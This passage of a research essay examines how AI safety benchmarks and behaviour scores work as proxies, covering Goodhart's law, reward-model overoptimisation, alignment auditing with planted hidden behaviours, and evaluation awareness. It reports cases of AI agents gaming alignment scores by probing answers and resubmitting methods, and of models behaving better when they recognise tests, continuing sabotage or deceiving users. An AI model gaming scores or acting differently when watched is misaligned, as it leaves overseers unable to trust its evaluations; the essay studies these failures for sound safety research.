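Ren and colleagues accept this, and mainly advise safety researchers to work on problems that larger models won't fix anyway. A high correlation can give a funder a reason to spend money elsewhere. It gives a company choosing between two existing models much less reason to ignore the test, because the company wants the model that makes fewer mistakes, whatever the cause.

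A low correlation is even less informative, because safety scores assigned at random would have about zero correlation with capability. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean a test is good.

A strongly negative correlation with capability is also a problem. Ren and colleagues consider tests with such a correlation unlikely to be used for safetywashing, because a developer can't raise the score just by making a model more capable. But WMDP measures what a model knows about dangerous subjects and gives higher safety scores to models that know less, so it tracks capability about as closely as QuALITY does, and a model can score well just by being incompetent. AgentHarm, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues examined, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails looks as safe as one that refuses.

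We remove capability from the comparison to find differential safety progress, meaning technical improvements that increase safety disproportionately compared with a system's other properties. Suppose that in past models, each extra point on a capabilities score came with four more points on a safety test. If a new model is two points more capable, we would expect it to gain eight points on the safety test. If it gains 11, the other three might be differential progress. If it gains eight, the developer may have done nothing for safety beyond building a more capable model.

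The same reasoning applies to a behaviour score that falls from 5% to 4%. If the developer's last few models each brought a similar drop without any new safety technique, a funder shouldn't give much credit to a technique introduced with the latest model. A better test would apply the technique to one copy of a model and leave another copy alone, so that differences in capability are less likely to confuse the result. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers tend to abandon such controls once a test becomes popular, because making models more capable can also raise the score.

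Differential progress doesn't guarantee that the danger has fallen. A new model can be safer than we would expect for its capability and still be more dangerous than the last one. Anthropic thought this was probably true of Claude Mythos Preview.

### Tests that share a name but disagree

Things other than capability can also be confused with safety. Two tests that both measure fraud should rank models in roughly the same order, and should agree with each other more than either agrees with a test of something else. Psychologists have used this kind of check since the 1950s.

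In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined five popular tests of whether models comply with harmful requests, all of which take their categories of harm from AI companies' usage policies. They separated each test into its prompts and its scorer, which is the AI judge with its instructions and scale. They then ran all 25 combinations of prompts and scorer on 13 open models.

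The choice of scorer could greatly change the result. When two scorers rated the same responses to prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions test, the test's own scorer counted 97% as unsafe and the JailbreakBench scorer counted about 12%. The first counted almost any kind of answer as unsafe, while the second counted only answers with specific harmful details. Changing the scorer seemed to affect the results more than changing the prompts did, though 13 models aren't enough to be confident about that.

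The tests mostly agreed about which models were the safest and the least safe, but disagreed about those in the middle. A model specialised for finance moved nine places in the ranking depending on the combination of prompts and scorer. A company could use one of these tests to rule out the worst models, but would need several to choose between two that were fairly close.

Agreement also varied by type of harm. In only four of the ten categories, different tests of the same harm agreed more with each other than tests of different harms within one benchmark did. The tests agreed fairly well on concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but poorly on privacy, political campaigning and hate, where whether a response is harmful depends more on context.

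Desai and colleagues found similar disagreement among tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content. They are careful not to conclude that the tests are badly made. A word like "bias" covers many different things, so two good tests of it can measure different things and disagree. Readers can't tell from a test's name alone which of these it measures.

Sometimes a proxy is misleading because of its scoring formula. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides which are unsafe. The headline score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that labels everything unsafe gets 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this score would beat five of the 21 models they tested, all of which could at least partly tell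 safe records from unsafe ones.

A large review suggests that such problems are common. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 language model benchmarks, covering ability as well as safety. Roughly half tested something abstract, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness", without a clear and uncontested definition. Only about half justified the claim that they measured what they were supposed to, and 38% reused material from existing benchmarks or exams. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models, so sampling error could explain some of the reported differences.

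Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and examined which risks they could find. They classified 170 (81%) as testing only for predefined risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 searched for new examples of anticipated risks, five covered known problems from machine learning research that safety tests usually overlook, and only two looked for problems that nobody had foreseen. Most of the benchmarks (79%) relied on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those included a principled reason for where the lines between levels were drawn.

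These percentages count an obscure benchmark as much as one that every developer uses, so they may not represent the tests that influence real decisions. But the problem with predefined risks applies to popular tests too, because a model can pass every test for the dangers people have thought of and still be dangerous in some other way.

### When improving the proxy does harm

Even if researchers fixed all of these problems, they would have only construct validity. Medicine has a famous example of why that isn't enough.

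In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the irregular beats, so many doctors prescribed them, expecting them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did. It enrolled patients whose irregular beats had already responded to one of the drugs and randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo.

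According to the trial's 1991 report, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs (8.3%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). Abnormal heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo.

Doctors could count irregular heartbeats accurately, and the count predicted who was likely to die. But the drugs that suppressed these beats also affected the heart in other ways, and those effects did more harm than the suppression did good.

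In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for when a surrogate can stand in for the real outcome. Let *Z* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome. The treatment has to affect the surrogate, the surrogate has to predict the outcome, and the following has to hold:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The whole effect of the treatment on the outcome has to show up in the surrogate, so that once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they received doesn't improve our prediction of the outcome. The drugs tested in CAST failed this condition, because patients taking them died more often than we would expect from their heart rhythms.

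For AI, *Z* could be a new kind of safety training, *S* a behaviour score and *T* serious harm in real use. Suppose two models both misbehave in 4% of test situations, but only one of them had the new training. For the score to meet Prentice's criterion, the two models must be equally dangerous. They wouldn't be if the new training had mainly taught the model to recognise tests, or if it had stopped the kinds of misconduct the test covers while making others more likely.

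The criterion is demanding even in medicine, because checking it requires data on the true outcome, which researchers hoped to avoid collecting. Once a surrogate passes, they can use it to judge similar treatments more quickly, but it may fail for a drug that works differently. Likewise, a behaviour score that is a good surrogate for safety under one training method might be a bad one under the next.

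### What a comparable test for AI would need

A trial like CAST for an AI safety proxy would need an intervention that improves the proxy, a comparison group without the intervention, and a count of the harm in each group. Enough harm would have to occur to reveal any difference between the groups, and the trial would have to be repeated for different kinds of intervention.

The first two would be easier than in medicine. A developer can copy a model exactly, give one copy the new training, and randomly assign users to each. For common and fairly minor problems, it could also count the outcomes, to see whether a trained copy with a better behaviour score deletes fewer files that it shouldn't or makes fewer false claims to have finished its work. A company with millions of users could probably find out in weeks.

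*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that researchers can check some of the assumptions behind a medical chatbot benchmark by reading conversations, but need data on real-world outcomes to check others. A transcript may show that a chatbot gave good advice without showing whether the patient followed it or got better.

Such a trial is mostly impossible for catastrophic harm, partly because the events are too rare. CAST reached a clear answer with about 1,500 patients because roughly one in 17 of them died. At a death rate of one in 100,000, probably no one in either group would have died.

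Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out what this means for safety tests that try to tell whether a model causes some harm at a particular rate or at half that rate. If the higher rate is below about one in 70,000, then 100,000 independent tests without a failure would not halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one. Kaur, who works at the research lab of a security company, thinks tests are still useful for more common harms. When the higher rate is 1%, 458 tests without a failure would reduce the same odds by a factor of ten.

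Another difficulty is that a million copies of a model share the same flaws, so a rare situation could trigger the same failure in all of them. This makes them unlike a million patients, who differ enough that one person's unusual reaction to a drug affects only that person. To learn whether a training method generally makes models safer, researchers would have to apply it to many separately trained models, which would be extremely expensive for the largest ones.

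Researchers can instead use a less serious outcome that they can produce in a laboratory. For example, in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 small models to please simulated users. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for responses that get high marks. Half of the users, including one who wanted an excuse to drink, liked harmful responses. The outcome was how much more a model learned to encourage or flatter these users than the other users.

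They then checked whether seven existing safety tests could have predicted which models would go wrong. All seven had fallen below the 40% line in the study by Ren and colleagues, so they seemed to measure something other than capability. Most were poor predictors. The sycophancy test did very well in one of the three settings, where users asked for advice about a harmful habit, with a correlation of −0.87 between a good score and later misconduct, but it wasn't reliable in the other two. The correlations for resisting jailbreaks were close to zero in two settings and only 0.21 in the third.

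The models' conduct before training also did little to predict their conduct afterward. In one setting, three models from the same family initially treated the two kinds of user the same. By the end of training, the smallest of the three had become more exploitative than two even smaller models that had looked worse at the start.

The models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and both the users and the judge were AI systems. The experiment also tested only whether scores predict later misconduct. Surrogate validity further requires that improving the scores reduces misconduct, and nobody tried to improve them. Eshuijs and colleagues could come closer to testing this by training some of the models to do better on the sycophancy test, leaving identical copies alone, and then exposing both groups to the same users. If the trained models behaved no better with those users than the copies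 did, a developer would have a good reason not to treat a higher score from that kind of training as progress.

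## What happens when a proxy becomes the goal

A developer that wants a better behaviour score can try several training methods and keep whichever one scores best. The score then decides which model people get, as well as describing it, and this tends to make it less informative. People call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". ("Target" there means whatever people aim at, which in this case is the proxy.)

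### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four ways in which this can happen, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart requires only that the proxy and the target are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but the tallest person available probably isn't the best player. Similarly, the training method with the highest honesty score is probably a good one, but some of its lead likely comes from luck or a quirk of the test.

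In extremal Goodhart, strong optimisation pushes a proxy into a range where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Suppose today's AI agents that ask for permission more often cause fewer accidents. A developer might train an agent to ask as often as possible. But if it asks a thousand times a day, its supervisors will probably start approving requests without reading them, and accidents could go up.

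*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes causal Goodhart, in which a proxy and its target are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the target. For example, companies with large safety teams might publish longer safety reports and also build safer models. A regulator that required longer reports would get them, but the models would be no safer. Similarly, the heart drugs in CAST suppressed irregular heartbeats but didn't prevent deaths.

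In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the proxy for their own purposes. A company could adjust a model until it falls just under a threshold that would require more safeguards. The model could also game the proxy by behaving well only when it detects a test.

The right response depends on the variant. "Embedded Agency" suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest to deal with, because we can use Bayes' rule to work out how much of a high score to believe. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the proxy and the target can look fine until it suddenly breaks down. It is therefore safer to stop optimising early. To rule out causal Goodhart, someone has to change the proxy and see whether the target changes too. Adversarial Goodhart is a reason to keep part of a test secret, as FAR.AI does with some of its attacks.

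### How much of a selected gain is real

Suppose a team tries eight training methods and measures how much each one improves a behaviour score. Some methods really do help more than others, but the measurements also contain errors, because the team tested too few situations or because the test partly rewards something other than safety. For each method:

measured gain = true gain + error

Assume that the true gains and the errors are independent, average zero, and follow normal distributions (bell curves). Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula that in this case becomes:

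expected true gain = measured gain × V(true gain) / (V(true gain) + V(error))

Here V is the variance, which measures how much the true gains or the errors differ between methods. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is 1/2, so a measured gain of 2 points implies an expected true gain of 1 point.

The method that scores best on a proxy is usually both good and lucky. If the true gains and the errors each have a standard deviation of 1 point, the measured gains have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The best of eight methods will score, on average, about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, or 2 points, and only 1 of those points will be real. If the errors had three times the variance of the true gains, only a quarter of the winner's lead over the mean would be real.

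Repeating the test can reveal an error that came from testing too few situations, because the winning method will on average gain only 1 point in a fresh set. But if the error arose because the judge scores apologetic answers higher, the method will gain 2 points again, however many situations the team adds. To detect this kind of error, the team needs a different test whose flaws are unrelated to those of the first.

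Choosing from more methods still helps in this simple model. The top-scoring of 100 methods would have an average measured gain of about 3.5 points and a true gain of about 1.8, compared with a true gain of 1 point when choosing among eight. Regressional Goodhart by itself inflates measured progress but doesn't reverse true progress.

The assumption of normal errors matters a lot, though. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model of a goal plus an error and finds only a weak effect if the errors are normal. But if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. For example, one training method in a thousand might confuse the judge so badly that it gives almost perfect marks to nonsense. A team that tried ten methods would probably never encounter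 it, but a team that tried ten thousand would probably choose it.

### Optimising until the real result gets worse

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation can go before it does harm. They studied reward models, which developers use because having people judge every response during training would be too slow. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which responses people would prefer. Its score is the proxy, and people's actual preferences are the target.

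Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive. The gold model labelled the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model for high scores from a small reward model, while checking how the gold model scored the results.

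They optimised in two ways. One was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model generates *n* responses and the small reward model is used to select the highest-scoring one. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. In both cases, they measured how far the responses had moved from those of the original model. This distance, *d*, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n*, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

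If *R* is the improvement in the gold score, the results fit these formulas:

best-of-*n*: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the optimisation method and the reward model. Roughly, α is how quickly the true score rises at first, and β is how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. For best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that value.

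If α were 1 and β were 0.25, best-of-*n* would give these results:

| Responses to choose from | Distance (*d*) | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

Choosing from 22,000 responses is no better than choosing from six. Someone who saw only the proxy score wouldn't notice, because the highest score the small reward model gives rises, on average, with the number of responses.

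Gao and colleagues developed their best-of-*n* formula using up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced over-optimisation, but making the language model larger barely affected it.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in the true score mainly to extremal Goodhart. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will eventually produce answers that are far too long. Regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall, because under the paper's assumptions the true score would keep rising with the proxy. The paper also warns that its formulas might stop working once models can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which it considered the models of 2022 too weak to do.

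*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reviews later research that found the same rise and fall in training methods without a separate reward model. Combining several reward models, or being pessimistic about uncertain scores, can reduce the damage.

Aouad and colleagues also worked out how the best achievable result depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues hadn't been able to describe cleanly. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the largest KL divergence that the developer allows, the true gain grows roughly in proportion to:

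√(min(log M, K))

The smaller of *K* and log *M* limits the gain. If *K* is much smaller than log *M*, the developer is wasting some of its data. If *K* is much larger, the developer is optimising beyond what the data can support, and the true score may fall. The safe amount of optimisation therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the formula about data by training small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest reward model, the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true gain. Log *M* alone did almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the conclusion that extra data brings quickly diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by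 only about 40%.

In both studies, an AI model stood in for people. This let the researchers see the true score, but it left out another possible gap, between what people approve of and what is good for them. A developer trying to reduce the danger from AI has no such score for danger, so it can't see when it has passed the peak.

### The case for a number to push up

Despite these problems, some researchers want alignment research to have a number to optimise. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks, who works on alignment at Anthropic, contrasts his field with research on making AI systems run faster, where it is easy to tell whether an idea worked. An alignment researcher who reduces flattery may not know whether they have made real progress or only fixed one symptom.

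Marks proposes a measure for alignment auditing, which investigates models for hidden problems. Researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask an AI agent to find it. They then give the agent a new tool, such as a way to search the model's training data, and score the tool by how much it increases the agent's success rate. An auditing researcher's job would be to build tools that increase that rate across a standard set of test models.

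The idea came from a 2025 Anthropic experiment. The team built three auditing agents, ran them many times on models with known problems, and repeated the runs with different sets of tools. Marks thought the comparison between tools was more important than the agents, because researchers could use it to compare techniques they had previously evaluated in completely different ways.

He had serious reservations about the evidence, though. The team had only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, so they had used it both to develop the agent and to measure the agent's performance. Building that model had taken the equivalent of 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work, although Marks thought he could make another in 1.5 to 3 months.

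Marks was also worried about relying on planted flaws. They are useful because researchers know the right answer and can count the problems the agent missed as well as those it found. But a tool might work only on planted flaws, perhaps because the training that creates them leaves unusual traces. He suggests also testing agents on real problems that people discovered after a model's release, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o.

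Sheshadri, Ewart, Marks and colleagues (2026) addressed the shortage of test models by building 56 of them for *AuditBench*. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation, or praising researchers only if they work at Anthropic. They trained four models to show each behaviour, using different combinations of training methods, and then trained the models not to admit to it.

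An auditing agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make up to ten guesses after each investigation, and it succeeded if an AI judge decided that any of them described the hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded about 37% of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and more than 50% of the time with either of the two best tools. Both tools used another AI model to write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

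Some tools that revealed good evidence on their own didn't help the agent much. The agent stopped using them too soon, followed false leads, or saw the right behaviour and didn't recognise its importance. This is a good argument for Marks's measure, because testing the tools alone would not have revealed the problem.

But the results also support his concern about planted flaws. The same behaviour was much easier to find when researchers planted it by training the model on made-up documents than when they used example conversations. If detection depends that much on how a flaw was planted, a tool's score on planted flaws may be a poor guide to its performance on flaws that arise naturally.

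### Whether science can follow a score

In the comments on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, the researcher Richard Ngo rejected the whole idea, arguing that great science comes from new ways of understanding a subject, which can't be judged by measures based on the old one. Before Darwin, predicting which problems in biology the theory of evolution would solve would have been about as hard as coming up with the theory. If physicists after Galileo had tried to improve some number, they wouldn't have known which one would lead to relativity.

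Ngo was also concerned about the effect on people new to the field. He argued that it's appropriate for them to be unsure what to work on, because nobody understands alignment well. He wants them to try to understand it better than anyone else does, and he thinks a bad measure is worse than none because it misleads people.

Marks agreed that bad measures are worse than none, but said he was proposing a particular measure rather than measures in general, so critics should explain what is wrong with that one. He argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is an excellent way to show that an insight is real. Physicists in 1945 showed that they understood the atom by producing a far bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Marks accepted that a major theoretical advance could change which problems are important, and so make a measure obsolete.

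People who disagree about whether the measure is useful may disagree less than it seems, because it could be good for some decisions and bad for others. Someone choosing between two auditing tools needs to know which one finds more problems. A funder choosing between auditing tools and a new theory of how AI systems form goals shouldn't use the same score, because the theory might not improve the score for years, even if it eventually turned out to be much more important.

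Another commenter, Fabien Roger, had a narrower objection. He expected most techniques to succeed either almost never or almost always on a given test model, so he thought raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% was much less important than finding a technique that obviously helps a lot. Some of the later results fit this. In one group of models, the agent never detected the models' opposition to AI regulation without special tools, but a tool that answers questions about a model's internal state raised its success rate to 88%. An average across all the models would hide most of that difference.

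Ryan Greenblatt's main concern was that the test models would be too unlike the AI systems that worry him most. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so just talking to them works well. He doesn't expect this to work on systems that are good at hiding their intentions. The success rate could therefore improve because of tools that won't work on the systems where they are most needed.

### AI systems that optimise an alignment score

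Since that exchange, AI systems have started doing the optimising. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles supervising AI systems smarter than people. The task was to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. Their score was the performance gap recovered:

(result − weak model's performance) / (strong model's best performance − weak model's performance)

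The strong model's best performance is how well it does when researchers train it on correct answers. For example, if the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model reaches 80% at best, and a new method gets the strong model to 75%, the method has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting existing methods and recovered 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The data were people's preferences between chat responses, and the score came from examples the researchers had kept out of training.

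The gains carried over only partly to other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, still about twice the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but worsened results in coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's full training system, and it improved the result by half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they didn't adapt the method well enough, and they tried only one, so this is weak evidence that such methods can't work at that scale.

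The agents also gamed the score in ways nobody on the team had predicted. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model's judgements. In another case, agents worked out the correct answers by changing their answer to one question at a time, resubmitting the whole set and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

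A second study, from August 2026, used better-protected scores. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents invented training methods for small models and tried to improve the models' scores on three to five tests of each failure at once. The agents never saw the test questions, and another test of each failure was completely hidden from them.

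For each test, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method had closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *k* fractions together and takes the *k*th root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60%. This made it hard to win by exploiting the flaws of a single test.

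The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. On deception, they closed an average of 85% of the gap, according to Anthropic, while methods from six experienced researchers closed an average of 20%. The comparison is unfair to the researchers, who couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this selection inflates it, as in the regressional calculation.

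These gains carried over much better than those in the April study. The best methods beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten failures and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also nearly always reduced bad behaviour in automated audits with a tool called Petri. This is good evidence that the agents did more than learn to pass particular tests.

Giving the agents several tests to improve seems to have mattered. When Chen and colleagues gave one team a single test of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. The team would normally have used two other tests as well. The method closed only 2.0% of the gap on one of them and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other. Three more teams each optimised for a different jailbreak test, and their winning methods brought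 almost no average improvement on the tests the teams hadn't seen.

Even with several tests, the highest score didn't always mean the safest model. For two kinds of failure, Chen and colleagues took methods from different places in the ranking and ran Petri on the resulting models. Lower audit scores are safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
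| Better than a tenth of methods | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Going from the bottom to the middle of the ranking made a big difference, but going from the middle to the top made little or none. This could be the flat part of the curve that Gao and colleagues found, but four methods per failure are too few to show that. Higher test scores might have stopped making the models safer, or such small models might have been about as safe as they could get. The lowest-ranked methods are clearer evidence against trusting small gains. The one for deception slightly improved the test scores, but the audit found more deception than in the untrained model.

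Agents could also raise the score by making a model refuse more. Chen and colleagues ran a separate week-long experiment on a larger model, with ten kinds of harm to reduce at once, and rejected any version that refused harmless requests more often than the original. The best version that passed scored 21.6. The highest score overall was 48.0, but that version refused too many harmless requests. Without that check, the researchers would have chosen it and believed they had made more than twice as much progress.

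Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". This is a deliberate form of regressional Goodhart.

The hidden tests and the Petri audits are still proxies. The study shows that gains on some tests can carry over to others, but it didn't measure harm in real use or check whether the gains would last through further training on other tasks. A developer could reasonably use the agents to find promising methods for addressing failures it already knows how to measure, but would have much less reason to conclude that the resulting model is safe overall.

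Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this last step is the dangerous one. Running a test may be easy, but someone still has to judge what the result implies about a more capable model, and people often get this wrong. If developers train AI systems to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that people don't notice. This could happen even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

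More evidence might not help if it all rests on the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe but rely on the same wrong theory of how such models behave. Someone who treated the papers as independent evidence would be far too confident that the model is safe. The problem could get worse once AI systems design the measures as well as optimise them, because an unnoticed flaw in one measure would then affect every project that used it.

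## Behaviour scores when models recognise that they are being tested

Petri, the tool that Chen and colleagues used to check their agents' methods, produces behaviour scores from simulated conversations. Anthropic released it in October 2025 so that anyone could run audits like those it runs on its own models, and the nonprofit Meridian Labs now maintains it. Anyone who uses these scores to predict real conduct must assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere, and that assumption is getting harder to defend.

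### How an audit produces a score

An audit starts with a scenario, usually a short written instruction. It might call for a situation in which the model's professional duties conflict with its ethics. An AI system called the auditor runs the test. It plays the user and makes up what the model under test (the target) sees when it opens a file or sends an email. An AI judge then marks the transcript for traits such as deceiving the user or cooperating with misuse. The behaviour score for each trait is the average mark across all transcripts.

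Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a version of Petri with 181 scenarios. Two auditors, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, each run every scenario once, which gives 362 transcripts for each target. Three judges from three companies mark each transcript, so every score is an average of 1,086 marks.

Anthropic's internal audit of Claude Opus 4.8 was bigger, using about 1,300 scenarios and two auditors for roughly 2,600 sessions. In some sessions, the target model had real tools on an isolated computer or continued a copy of a real work session. But both auditors were Claude models. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical reading of the results, warns that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions.

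An average can also hide how bad the worst sessions were. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview, puts the model's overall misaligned behaviour at about 1.4 on a scale from 1 to 10. If a 1 means that the judge saw no misconduct, that score could come from four sessions in ten rated 2, with the rest rated 1, or from one session in 22 rated 10, with the rest rated 1, which would be much more worrying.

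Anthropic warns that Petri scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on what share of scenarios give the model a chance to misbehave. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios where it has the chance. It scores 5% if half of all scenarios offer that chance, but 4% if only 40% do.

Scores on Anthropic's audit mostly improved during 2026. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6's rate of misaligned behaviour to be about as low as Opus 4.5's. Mythos Preview then improved on nearly every safety measure, and Opus 4.8 matched or beat it on several. Anthropic rated Mythos 5, released in June, roughly level with Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. It reported that Opus 5 got the best results up to that point. Mythos 5.1 then did slightly worse.

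A narrower test can rank the same models differently from a broad audit. Mythos Preview did very well in Anthropic's audit but worst in a UK AISI test that put models partway through an attempt to sabotage safety research and measured how often they continued. It continued 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 later scored 1%.

### Two explanations for a falling score

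A model's score can fall because the model behaves better, or because it recognises more of the tests and is on its best behaviour when it does. Let *p* be the share of sessions in which the model recognises the test, *R* its rate of misconduct in those sessions, and *U* its rate in the sessions where it doesn't recognise the test. The score is a weighted average of the two rates:

observed rate = p × R + (1 − p) × U

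Here is a case in which the score halves although neither rate changes:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the model recognises the test (*p*) | 25% | 75% |
| Misconduct when it recognises the test (*R*) | 2% | 2% |
| Misconduct when it doesn't (*U*) | 10% | 10% |
| Observed rate | 8% | 4% |

If the old model recognises 25% of tests, and misbehaves in 2% of those and 10% of the rest, its score is 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 10% = 8%. If the new model has the same two rates but recognises 75% of tests, its score is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% = 4%. In real use, where a model should rarely suspect a test, both would misbehave about 10% of the time. With the same two rates, recognition would need to rise only from 62.5% to 75% for the score to fall from 5% to 4%.

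The same effect can hide a real improvement. Suppose a developer's next model misbehaves less in both kinds of session, at a rate of 1% when it recognises the test and 8% when it doesn't, but recognises only a quarter of the tests. It would score 6.25%, which looks worse than the 4% above.

Testers usually know that a model has recognised a test only if it writes this in its reasoning, so they can't reliably solve the problem by looking only at sessions in which the model doesn't recognise the test. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for examining the inside of Mythos Preview found it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing anything about it.

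Sessions in which a model recognises the test contain different scenarios from those in which it doesn't, so comparing the two can also mislead. The most contrived scenarios may be both the easiest to recognise as tests and the most tempting to misbehave in. If so, a model might misbehave more in the sessions it recognises, even though recognising them made it behave better.

Testers can't always tell whether recognition is rising or falling. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on the model's test results, notes that in Anthropic's audit Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview did, while results from Petri showed the opposite. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because it mentioned being tested so often that the results would not be reliable.

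### Evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test

The most direct way to find out whether recognising a test changes how a model behaves is to reduce that recognition and see whether the model behaves worse. Anthropic did this with an early version of Opus 4.8 by changing its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads and writes.

The researchers recorded the model's activations for a prompt describing a test and for a matching prompt describing an ordinary conversation, and used the difference as a pattern associated with being tested. They found two more patterns in a similar way, one for being monitored and one for acting differently when watched. They then weakened each pattern while the model worked through 200 scenarios, chosen partly because models tended to mention being tested in them.

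All three changes made Opus 4.8 mention tests less and misbehave moderately more. It more often cooperated with misuse, deceived users, and left out important facts. Self-preservation and power-seeking stayed rare. Misconduct also rose when Anthropic ran this kind of experiment on earlier models.

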